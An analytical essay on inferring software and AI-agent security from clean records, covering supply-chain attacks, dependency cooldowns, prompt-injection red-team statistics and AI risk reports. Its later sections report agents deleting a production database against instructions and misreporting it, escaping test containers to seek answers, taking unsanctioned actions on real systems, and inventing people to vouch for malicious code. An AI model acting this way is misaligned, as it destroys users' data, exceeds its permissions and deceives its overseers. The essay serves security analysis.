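Heartbleed was a flaw in OpenSSL, free software that many websites use to encrypt their traffic. A computer could check that a connection was still open by sending a short text and stating its length, and the other computer would send the text back. OpenSSL didn't check the stated length. If someone sent one letter and claimed to have sent 64,000, the server returned the letter followed by thousands of characters from its memory, which could include passwords. Software that works as intended states the true length, so ordinary connections never triggered the flaw. The flaw first appeared in a version from March 2012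 and became public in April 2014.

Log4Shell, a flaw in the Java logging package Log4j, went unnoticed for longer. When logged text contained a certain pattern, Log4j would look up an address and could then fetch and run code from it. The feature dated from 2013. An Alibaba engineer reported the problem on 24 November 2021, according to Industrial Cyber's *CSRB report not aware of any significant Log4j-based attacks on critical infrastructure*. Usernames and search terms hardly ever contain the pattern, so eight years of logging them had barely tested for the flaw. The same article reports that a US government review board found no authoritative source on how widely attackers had exploited the flaw, partly because many organizations don't collect that information.

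AI models have since found much older flaws. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) reports that this Anthropic model found thousands of serious flaws, many of them ten or twenty years old. The oldest it describes had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. An attacker could crash a machine by sending it a message with a sequence number about two billion away from the expected one, a gap that never occurs in real connections.

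A 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, which most large video services rely on, shows that widespread use and heavy testing can miss a bug. FFmpeg numbers the slices of each video frame and uses the number 65,535 to mean "no slice", so a frame with 65,536 slices makes it write to the wrong part of memory. Real videos have only a handful of slices per frame, so ordinary use would not trigger the flaw. Researchers had also tested FFmpeg with millions of randomly generated files, and Anthropic reports that automated tests had run the faulty line five million times without catching it.

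If those five million runs were independent tests, the rule of three would put the chance of a random file triggering the flaw below one in 1.6 million. That is reassuring to someone who plays ordinary videos. It is no protection against an attacker, who doesn't choose files at random and can build one that triggers the flaw every time. (This particular flaw is hard to use for anything worse than a crash, in Carlini and colleagues' view.)

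### What age and wide use do show

Years of use are good evidence that a package will handle ordinary inputs, and for many programs that is most of what matters. Cox counts wide use in a package's favour because more users find new bugs faster and somebody is likely to take over if the maintainer leaves. He also suggests checking how often a package has had security problems. A clean security history is stronger evidence for a popular package than for an obscure one that nobody has examined.

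People take a long time to find security flaws, even when they are looking. *Original Sin of npm* (Robinson, Ikram and colleagues, 2026) studied about 1,500 known flaws in npm packages. The median flaw was published 71 months after the first release that contained it, and the most serious flaws took slightly longer than the rest. *A Survey on Common Threats in npm and PyPi Registries* (2021) cites a median of three years for PyPI, the equivalent collection for Python.

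These medians give a rough idea of how much evidence a clean security history provides. Suppose an npm package contains either one such flaw or none. If it has one, the chance that nobody will have published it after 71 months is about even. Six years without a published flaw are therefore only about twice as likely for a package with no flaw as for a package with one. Even this ratio overstates the evidence, because the study could include only flaws that somebody eventually found.

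A deliberate search for flaws gives better evidence about a package's safety than years of use. The search that found the OpenBSD flaw took a thousand runs of the model and cost less than $20,000 in total. If a similar search finds most of the serious flaws in comparable software but none in a given package, a developer learns more from it than from six years without an incident. Because such searches are cheap, attackers can run them too, which makes past experience a poorer guide.

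### A good record and a bad release

Years of trouble-free use of one version of a dependency don't show that the next version is safe. In 2018 an attacker added malicious code to event-stream, a popular npm package, to steal Bitcoin from users of one mobile app. The tools that install packages check each download against a digital fingerprint of the expected code, so the attacker couldn't alter version 3.3.5 without many users noticing. Instead, as Cox recounts, the attacker published version 3.3.6 and waited for people to upgrade. The malicious code was in a second package that the new version listed as a dependency, and nobody discovered it for two and a half months.

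In late 2021, a contributor calling himself Jia Tan began sending useful changes to xz Utils, a set of compression tools used throughout the Linux world. Its maintainer eventually trusted him enough to share control. In February 2024, after more than two years of apparently honest work, he released a version with a hidden backdoor that could have let him take over many Linux servers. An honest contributor and a patient attacker would both have behaved well for those two years, so his clean record was little evidence that he was honest.

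Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, found the backdoor about five weeks after its release. Cox writes in *Fifty Years of Open Source Software Supply Chain Security* that Freund noticed the program handling remote logins on his machine was using more processing power than usual. He was not looking for an attack, and he might have missed a backdoor that used slightly less.

*Supply-chain attacks* reach their victims through software or services they trust. In September 2025 an attacker tricked one npm maintainer into giving up his login details and published altered versions of chalk, debug and about a dozen other packages. Together, people download these packages more than two billion times a week. According to GitHub's *The case for a cooldown*, the altered versions were available for about two hours. At the usual rate, people would download the packages about 24 million times in two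 hours, though many of those downloads would be of older, harmless versions.

Later that month, a worm called Shai-Hulud began to spread through npm on its own. It stole developers' publishing credentials and used them to infect other packages those developers maintained. A descendant, ChainDrop, appeared on 4 August 2026 and infected 444 packages in under four hours, according to Likhith's count that day (2026). *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* (Muncaster, 2026) puts the infected packages' combined installs at about two billion a month.

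Microsoft found that the worm downloaded a package's latest release, inserted itself, raised the last part of the version number by one and published the result. The new version looked like a small bug fix, and many projects accept those automatically. Some infected releases carried a valid signed record of where they had been built, because the attackers controlled the project's own publishing system.

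### A thousand small risks

Suppose a program has 1,000 dependencies, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of a compromise that reaches the program. These figures are invented. If compromises are independent, the chance of at least one in a year is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^1,000 ≈ 9.5%

The chance of ten years without an incident is (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000, or about 37%. More than a third of companies in this position would therefore have a perfect record, but each would still face a 9.5% risk of an incident in the eleventh year. The table compares this with a higher and a lower risk per dependency.

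| Yearly risk per dependency | Yearly risk for the program | Chance of ten clean years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 63% | 0.005% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9.5% | 37% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1% | 90% |

Ten clean years practically rule out the top row, but they favour the bottom row over the middle one by only about 2.5 to 1. By the exact form of the rule of three, the record is compatible with a yearly risk of up to 26%.

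One stolen login or one worm can affect many packages together, so compromises are not independent. If they always hit ten of the program's dependencies at a time, the same average rate per dependency would give only a 1% chance of trouble in any year and a 90% chance of ten years without trouble. The company would be attacked less often, but each attack would be harder to clean up. Clean records at other companies that use the same packages also add less evidence than one might hope, because those companies were largely exposed to the same compromises.

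### How quickly do people catch malicious packages?

The answer depends heavily on which packages researchers count. *Backstabber's Knife Collection* (2020) found that malicious packages had been available for an average of 209 days (median 67) before anyone publicly reported them. One, created by taking over an abandoned package, was available for 1,216 days. *Towards Measuring Supply Chain Attacks on Package Managers for Interpreted Languages* (2020) describes a search that found 339 malicious packages nobody had reported. About a fifth of the malware had stayed available for over 400 days and had more than 1,000 downloads.

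Detection has since become much faster for some packages. *IntelliRadar* (2024) describes a system that collects reports of malicious packages. It picked up about 4,500 malicious npm packages and 549 on PyPI on the day they were released. GitHub cites a review of 21 widely reported attacks between 2018 and 2026, and several of the best-known malicious releases in that review disappeared within hours.

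Widely reported attacks tend to involve popular packages, which many people and automated scanners watch. Obscure packages get less attention. Arghire (2026), in *Long-Running NPM Malware Campaign Accumulates 40,000 Downloads*, reported in October on attackers who had published eight malicious packages since August 2023. Forty thousand downloads in three years is tiny beside two billion a week. So popularity offers protection because others are likely to notice an attack soon, but it also attracts attackers. All these figures leave out malicious packages that nobody has caught yet, which makes detection look faster than it is.

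### Keeping the old version

A developer can *pin* a dependency by telling the installation tool to keep using one exact version. Pinning takes little effort and would have protected existing users of event-stream and of the packages ChainDrop infected. It works best with a fingerprint of the code as well as a version number. *Dependency cooldowns* reports that when attackers compromised the security scanner Trivy in March 2026, they replaced the code behind existing version labels. A label alone could therefore have pointed to malicious code.

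A package pinned to one version keeps that version's flaws. An unpatched flaw led to the 2017 breach at Equifax, an American credit agency. On 7 March, the makers of Apache Struts, a package for building websites, announced a serious flaw and released a fix. Equifax received a warning the next day, but two scans of its systems missed some of the affected servers. Someone broke into them on 10 March and ran a single harmless command. In May, attackers broke in and began stealing the personal details of 148 million people, and Equifax took eleven weeks to notice.

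Cox concludes that delaying an upgrade is usually riskier than making it quickly, provided the developer has good tests. He adds that ten small upgrades are less work than one big one. A developer who never updates a package because it has never caused trouble will eventually have to make a big upgrade, possibly in a hurry.

### Waiting a few days

A compromise is to wait until a new release has been public for a while before updating, a delay developers call a *cooldown*. In July 2026 GitHub, the site where most open-source developers keep their code, made three days the default for Dependabot, its tool for proposing updates. By then most of the popular installation tools offered a similar setting. Some update tools had offered one since 2019, although *Package Managers Need to Cool Down* (Nesbitt, 2026) notes that one advertised it as a way to receive fewer update requests.

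Waiting before updating a dependency is so little trouble that projects that try it tend to keep doing it. Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues (2026), in *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects*, looked at 1,462 popular projects during the ten months after the cooldown feature appeared. Only 135 had adopted it, most often with a seven-day wait, and none of those had abandoned it altogether.

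How much it helps depends on how long an attack takes to come to light.

| Attack | Time until someone noticed | Would a seven-day wait have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| chalk and debug, 2025 | about 2 hours | Yes |
| axios, 2026 | hours | Yes |
| xz Utils, 2024 | about 5 weeks | No |
| event-stream, 2018 | about 2.5 months | No |

On 31 March 2026, attackers compromised axios, a very widely used npm package, through a maintainer's account. Waiting a week before installing new releases would have missed most of the malicious packages in the 2020 data, where the median time to detection was 67 days.

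Developers who wait a few days before installing a new release are treating the absence of complaints as a sign that it is safe. If people catch 80% of malicious releases within three days, three days without a report cut the odds that a release is malicious to a fifth. If they catch only 10%, the odds fall by only a tenth. Sonatype's *Software Dependency Cooldowns Are a Symptom, Not a Strategy* makes the related point that waiting can provide time but can't show whether a release is safe. Sonatype has an interest in saying this because it sells tools for checking packages, but the point is sound. Attackers can also program their code to stay inactive until the waiting period ends.

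Critics also object that waiting postpones security fixes. Dependabot's default therefore doesn't apply to updates that fix a known flaw, and Willison (2026) recommends watching for security announcements and treating those updates separately. Waiting still delays fixes that maintainers release before they announce the flaw. Robinson and colleagues found that 83% of flaws were fixed before publication. The median gap was 19 days, so in about half of cases a developer who waited a week would still have had the fix well before the flaw became public, though an attacker who studies new releases might work out the flaw sooner. Once a flaw is public, even a three-day delay can be too long, as it was for Equifax.

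The harder objection is that waiting works only if somebody else finds the problem first. Willison openly describes the practice as giving releases a few days and hoping that any attack will be "spotted by someone else". If everyone waited and nobody checked the new releases, attacks would start a few days later.

Some of the people who look for problems in a package don't need to use it. Security companies scan new releases automatically, and a registry's own checks removed the package that one of Anthropic's models had published during a test. But Freund found the xz backdoor because he was running the new version, and if users waited longer to update, fewer of them could make that kind of discovery early. This seems a good reason for companies that benefit from waiting to help pay for scanning, but a weak reason for any one of them to install new releases right away.

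### Limiting the damage, and using less

Datadog points out that an accidental flaw that has been in a package for years would pass any waiting period. Running a dependency in a *sandbox*, which restricts what it can reach, helps against both accidental flaws and deliberate attacks, even if nobody has noticed them. The malicious code in event-stream, for example, used parts of the system that had nothing to do with the package's job. Web browsers have isolated their extensions this way for years, but Cox found that isolating ordinary packages was rare and too difficult.

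Some partial measures take less effort. ChainDrop ran from a script that npm executes before it finishes installing a package. Developers who had disabled such scripts would have blocked that route, though packages that need them would have required extra work. Keeping passwords that grant broad access off the machines that build software would have left the worm with less to steal.

The remaining option is fewer dependencies. Halving the 1,000 dependencies in the earlier example would reduce the yearly risk from 9.5% to 4.9%. However, developers then have to write the missing code themselves, and their version will start with no history of use and no outside readers. Cox's team at Google took this route with a text-searching package that had a history of security flaws. They first planned to isolate the riskiest part, then replaced it, and finally rewrote the whole package, which few companies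 could justify doing.

Suppose a compromise would cost a company $1 million and an hour of a developer's time costs $100. Removing one dependency is then worth about $100 a year. If replacing it takes a day, the change takes eight years to pay for itself, even if the replacement has no flaws. Spending an hour inspecting each of the 1,000 packages would cost $100,000, as much as a year's expected loss, and every new release would need another inspection. "Let's see what happens" is therefore more reasonable than it sounds, at least for a package that would be hard to replace and can't reach anything valuable. But copying an eight-line function into the program takes a few minutes and pays for itself within weeks.

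## What does the record so far show about the security of AI agents?

Many people have adopted AI agents the way Cox says programmers adopt dependencies, with a "let's see what happens" attitude. In December 2025, Johann Rehberger warned that companies let agents act on text from strangers, and that because most runs end well, people stop checking on the grounds that "it worked last time". *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (Willison, 2025) quotes his main criticism, that organizations "confuse the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security".

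### A forecast that kept failing

Willison (2026) shares this worry in *LLM predictions for 2026, shared with Oxide and Friends*. In January he forecast that coding agents would have a "Challenger disaster" within a year. The worst version would be a worm that infects people's computers through prompt injection and then adds itself to the software packages they publish. But he also admitted that every six months he had predicted a headline-grabbing prompt injection attack, "and every six months it doesn't happen".

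Failed forecasts of a major attack are also evidence. If six had failed, each for a successive half-year, there would have been six half-years without a major attack. The probability of that is 1.6% if the chance of a major attack in any half-year is 50%, and 74% if it is 5%. The six quiet half-years would therefore favour the 5% estimate by 47 to 1, and anyone who had thought a major attack was overdue should have become much less sure.

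That calculation treats all six half-years as equally good tests. Few people gave agents unrestricted access to their computers before 2025, so attackers had little to gain from targeting them. If only the last two half-years count, the ratio falls to 3.6 to 1. By Laplace's rule, the chance of a major attack in the following year is 22% after six half-years without one and 40% after two. Either figure was high enough to take the forecast for 2026 seriously. The failed forecasts mainly discredited Willison's timing, because a period in which few skilled attackers try is little evidence of whether agents would resist them.

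### How often attacks work when people try

Red-team tests measure a system's resistance directly by having people attack it to find its weaknesses. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 models. In each of 41 scenarios, an agent was doing an ordinary job, such as sorting email or fixing a bug, and the attacker controlled one piece of text that the agent would read. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and its final answer to the user concealed it.

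Attacks succeeded against every model. About 3% of all attempts worked, ranging from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, both models from 2025. These rates are less comforting than they look because an attacker loses little by failing and can try again. If attempts are independent, an attacker needs eight for an even chance against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 139 against Claude Opus 4.5. Attacks also kept succeeding at a steady rate throughout the competition, so the participants weren't running out of ideas.

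Attacks succeeded much more often in some other tests. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) cites an evaluation of coding agents that people use at work, including Claude Code, GitHub Copilot and Cursor, in which 50% to 80% of attacks succeeded. Part of the difference may come from what the researchers counted. The competition's total includes every participant's clumsy first guess, while a tester who starts with attacks known to work will see a much higher success rate.

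Dziemian and colleagues describe these percentages as an upper bound on vulnerability, not an estimate of how often attacks happen, because the competitors could see the agent's whole conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause. Real attackers seldom have these advantages. However, the results cover only single-turn attacks. An attacker who can watch how the agent responds and try again within the same conversation might succeed more often.

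### Attacks in ordinary use

Security breaches involving AI agents have now been documented. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, listed plausible threats in the 2025 edition of its report on agents. The 2026 edition lists known flaws, vendors' warnings and actual breaches in nearly every category, according to Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (2026).

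In February 2026 an attacker used planted instructions to hijack an automated process at Cline, a popular AI coding tool. *The AI security nightmare is here and it looks suspiciously like lobster* (Hart, 2026) reports that, as a result, a tampered version of Cline, available for about eight hours, installed a second AI agent, OpenClaw, on users' computers. OpenClaw is a legitimate program, so this was closer to a stunt than a robbery, but the attacker could have installed something much worse.

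A month later, attackers published backdoored versions of LiteLLM, a package that connects many agent programs to language models. People downloaded it nearly 47,000 times in three hours. This supply-chain attack didn't depend on any agent obeying planted text.

Whether Willison's forecast has come true depends on how it is read. A prompt injection attack on a coding tool made the news within six weeks of his January prediction. *SANDWORM_MODE npm worm* (2026) describes a self-spreading worm, close in kind to his worst case, that used hidden instructions to make AI assistants read out developers' passwords. But the far larger ChainDrop worm in August ran from ordinary installation scripts. No agent has yet clearly caused a disaster on the scale of Challenger by obeying planted text.

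### Why the tests look worse than the record

People have reported far fewer incidents than attack success rates of 3% or 50% might suggest, probably mostly because agents rarely meet a serious attack. Khodayari and colleagues report planted instructions on one page in 124,000, and at most 1.1% compliance when a page keeps its structure. At those rates, an agent reading pages at random would obey planted text at most about once in 11 million pages. This is only a rough guide, because real agents don't read at random. Red-team tests don't reflect the rarity of attacks because they plant one every time.

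The planted instructions that agents do encounter are also weak. In the same study, 54 templates accounted for 95% of them, and the most common one told the model to return random numbers. Thousands of the others came from people trying to protect their content from AI systems rather than steal anything. An agent could ignore such instructions for years without its owner learning how it would handle a stronger attack, such as the best entry in a competition with a $40,000 prize pool.

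Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web* (2026) quotes Google's researchers as finding that website authors had not copied the advanced attack methods in recent research. But the researchers also found 32% more malicious prompt injections in February 2026 than in November 2025, a pace that would triple the number in a year. Google left social media out of its search, although people have seen prompt injections there.

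Attackers may also have had easier ways to make money, in which case the break-even model predicts few attacks until agents hold more worth stealing. Some incidents may be missing from the record. To succeed in the competition, an attack usually had to leave no sign in the agent's final answer, and a real victim of such an attack who saw only the final answer would have nothing to report. Nobody knows how much of the gap this explains.

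### When nobody is attacking

In some of the year's most alarming incidents, agents did things nobody had asked for, with no attacker involved. In 2025, during ordinary use, a coding assistant from Replit deleted a production database despite explicit instructions to change nothing, then invented thousands of records and wrongly reported that the damage was irreversible. Most of the incidents that made headlines in 2026, though, happened during tests of the models' hacking skills.

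OpenAI's models entered Hugging Face's systems in July. One of them had broken out of an isolated container and was looking for the answers to its test, according to Willison (2026) in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*. Jungco reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Took 19 Unauthorised Actions During UK Cyber Tests* that the agent also reached four other public services.

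Anthropic then found the incidents in its old records, and in August Meta disclosed that its model Muse Spark had exploited a flaw at another company. Meta said a misconfiguration by Irregular, an outside testing firm, had given the model access to the internet. Irregular had also run the tests in which Anthropic's models broke into real systems, and one in which an OpenAI model did. The three developers' disclosures therefore partly share a cause, and counting them separately would exaggerate how often models get unintended access. The disclosures are better evidence of what models do with that access. Models from all three developers attacked real systems during hacking exercises, although some apparently thought their targets were part of the exercise.

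The most detailed account, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *Incident Report* (2026), describes 122 attempts at hacking challenges by agents running on seven models. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block hacking. It found 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of the attempts.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions |
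|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 |

The 44 clean runs don't show that the other five models behave better than GPT-5.6 Sol, because together they are compatible with a misbehavior rate of up to 6.6%. The runs also weren't independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used.

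In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to vouch for it. A human maintainer rejected the code. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but judged that several cases came close to causing it and that alert people, rather than a technical barrier, prevented it. Dillon calls near misses of this kind vulnerable.

AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models. It also admitted that it did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as the models became more capable.

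### Crash tests without seat belts

The essayist Hanania (2026), in *What if We're Already "Solving" Alignment?*, thinks people are drawing the wrong lesson from such incidents. He compares them to engineers who took the seat belts, airbags and automatic brakes out of cars, saw the damage to the crash-test dummies, and concluded that cars are inherently unsafe.

AISI's test fits this description well. AISI removed the filters and gave no specific instruction against deceiving people, and in some runs a faulty prompt made it seem to the agent that the task had no permitted solution. AISI stresses that the public can't get the models in this form, and that it has no clear indication of similar behaviour outside tests.

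Hanania adds that the risks of new technologies, medical ones aside, usually become apparent quickly. People died as soon as there were railways, cars and planes. If agents were comparably dangerous in ordinary use, their wide adoption should have produced more disasters by now. There is also evidence that simple precautions can work. The Hacker News (2026) describes a test in which a one-paragraph warning in an agent's standing instructions cut the spread of malicious text between agents to nearly zero. The most resistant model in the red-team competition withstood 99.5% of attacks.

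Hanania is right that AISI's 21% shouldn't be read as a rate for everyday work. But testing agents without safeguards is still useful because some people turn safeguards off, just as road safety regulators crash cars with unbelted dummies because some people ride unbelted. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed. The summer's incidents also involved at least one working safeguard, the container that OpenAI's model broke out of.

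The comparison also assumes that an agent's safeguards work as well as a car's. The chance of harm is the chance that the agent attempts something harmful multiplied by the chance that the safeguards fail to stop it. If an agent made such attempts in 21% of runs, the safeguards would have to stop 99.95% of them for only one in 10,000 runs to end in harm. Attempts are surely much rarer in ordinary work, so the safeguards can be less reliable, but someone still has to measure how reliable they are.

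The evidence on the security of AI agents is much less encouraging than Evans's figures for seat belts. eWeek's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk* (2026) cites a review of 78 studies, which found that attackers can get past many published defences by adapting to them. Dziemian and colleagues cite research in which adaptive attacks easily defeated defences with a previously reported attack success rate of zero. Those defences had clean records because nobody had yet tailored an attack to them. A safeguard can even help an attacker. A flaw in the coding tool Cursor let attackers use planted text to misuse commands on a pre-approved list, and because the commands were on the list, Cursor did not ask a human to approve them.

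A safeguard may also stop working without anyone noticing. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in a filter against chemical and biological misuse. During that time, part of the protection the company believed it had was missing. Gavish (2026), writing from Google's AI security team, says in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that prompt injection is not a problem one can "solve" and move on from.

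Hanania's point that risks appear quickly is strongest for dangers that ordinary use triggers, such as car crashes. Agents' blunders, like the one at Replit, did show up early. The point is weaker for attacks, which may start only once attackers have enough to gain, and for behaviour that depends on abilities the models have only just acquired.

### A record that soon goes out of date

Even a good record may come mostly from models the developer no longer uses. If the developer's 1,000 clean runs took a year, with a switch to a new model every two months, only about 167 runs involved the current one. The rule of three then gives an upper bound on the failure rate of 1.8% per run instead of 0.3%. About three of those 167 runs would have included hostile text, and three clean results are compatible with the current model failing in up to 63% of such encounters.

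The software around the model changes even faster. Of 53 agent projects that OWASP tracks, seven release updates at least daily, and one averaged a release every eight hours. At 1,000 runs a year, the developer would use each version of that program about once.

As with Waymo's software, the old version's record is still evidence about the new one if there is separate reason to think the new one is no worse. Greater capability isn't reason enough, because it was only weakly linked to resistance to attack in the red-team competition. Attackers' experience may carry over to a new version better than defenders' does, since some strategies in the competition worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against several families of models.

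Changing an agent's permissions can create a danger that its past runs never tested. Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for access to private data, exposure to untrusted text and the ability to send information out. A single instruction planted in the untrusted text can make an agent with all three send private data to an attacker. If an agent has had only the first two and a developer then lets it send email, none of its earlier runs tested for this kind of theft. Meta's "Rule of Two" follows the same idea and requires human approval for any agent that combines all three.

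The publisher of postmark-mcp, an add-on for AI agents, released fifteen harmless versions before adding a line that sent users' data elsewhere. The attacker behind the xz Utils backdoor also built up a clean record first.

### Forecasting failures that nobody has seen

A developer about to release a new model can't wait for a long record. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to learn more from a small test by measuring something like near misses. A model's answers vary, so a question that usually gets a harmless answer might get a harmful one once in 10,000 tries. The paper calls the chance of a harmful answer the question's *elicitation probability*. An ordinary test takes one answer per question, so it would almost always record a pass both for a question with a chance of one in 1,000 and for one with a chance of one in a million.

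Most of the danger usually lies in the few riskiest questions. The more questions people ask, the riskier the worst of them is likely to be. Jones and colleagues found that if *p* is the elicitation probability of the riskiest question, −ln p tends to shrink by the same factor each time the number of questions grows tenfold. In this invented example, it shrinks by a third.

| Number of questions | −ln p | Chance that the riskiest question gets a harmful answer |
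|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13.8 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 6.1 | 0.2% |
| 10,000 | 4.1 | 1.7% |
| 100,000 | 2.7 | 6.5% |

A developer with 1,000 test questions could measure the first three rows and forecast the other two by fitting a line to the ten riskiest questions. If the developer had taken only one answer to each question, they would almost certainly have seen no incidents and had no warning.

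To test their forecasting method, Jones and colleagues generated large sets of questions meant to extract instructions for making dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 900 of these questions to forecast the risk among 90,000, and 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure. For the riskiest question, the method underestimated the risk in 34% of tests, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. Most of this work measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, because sampling enough full answers takes a lot of computation. In a smaller experiment with full answers, they correctly predicted three times out of four whether the riskiest question would succeed more than half the time.

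A factor of ten is still a wide margin, since a forecast of 1% could mean anything from 0.1% to 10%. The forecasts covered at most a thousandfold increase, from hundreds of questions to hundreds of thousands, whereas people send deployed models billions. The experiments also tested models answering questions, not agents using tools. Above all, the method assumes that future questions come from the same mix as the test questions. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may adapt and that people may put a model to new uses, but they did not study either. Their method can therefore help a developer who plans to have an agent do the same job a thousand times more often, but not one who plans to change the job.

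### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic has published a series of judgments about the risk that a model's own misaligned actions will contribute to a catastrophe. Misaligned actions are roughly those that the people responsible for the model would reject if they fully understood them. The judgments don't cover ordinary theft through prompt injection, but they show how a company can revise its view of a risk as evidence comes in.

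Anthropic's *Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) called the risk "very low, but not completely negligible". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) lists experience with earlier models among the grounds for its assessment, which is partly an argument from a clean record. In April Anthropic kept the rating at "very low" but said the risk was higher than before, because it had seen some willingness in its AI to take misaligned actions to finish difficult tasks. In August it raised the rating to "low" and cited the recent cybersecurity incidents, as Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports.

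The blogger Zvi (2026) writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's arguments still supported its old view, "very low", but that the company chose "low" because it had become less certain of those arguments.

Bayes' rule shows why incidents can justify a higher rating even when they leave the most likely answer unchanged. To use invented numbers, suppose Anthropic was 90% confident that "very low" was right, and that a summer like that of 2026 was four times as likely if "very low" was wrong. The odds that it was right fall from 9:1 to 9:4. "Very low" is still more likely right than wrong, at 69%, but the chance that it is wrong has tripled, from 10% to 31%. If the expected harm is ten times greater when "very low" is wrong, the overall expected harm has roughly doubled.

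The August assessment still relies heavily on how little misalignment Anthropic has observed. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026) says the assessment's most important claim is that current models are unlikely to be able to hide misaligned behaviour from the company's monitoring. This amounts to assuming that the detection probability is high. Many of the assessment's later steps treat a lack of observed misalignment as evidence that there is little of it, which is sound only if that claim is true.

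Zvi doubts that Anthropic would notice, because the company missed its own models' break-ins until OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look. That is a fair criticism of the monitoring but not quite of the claim about hiding, because the models had left evidence in their transcripts and Anthropic found it quickly once it looked. A model that concealed its actions would be harder to catch, and the July search is little evidence of how Anthropic would do against one. When Anthropic published its new rating, it also had not yet reviewed the transcripts from AISI's tests, in which one of its models had invented people to vouch for malicious code.
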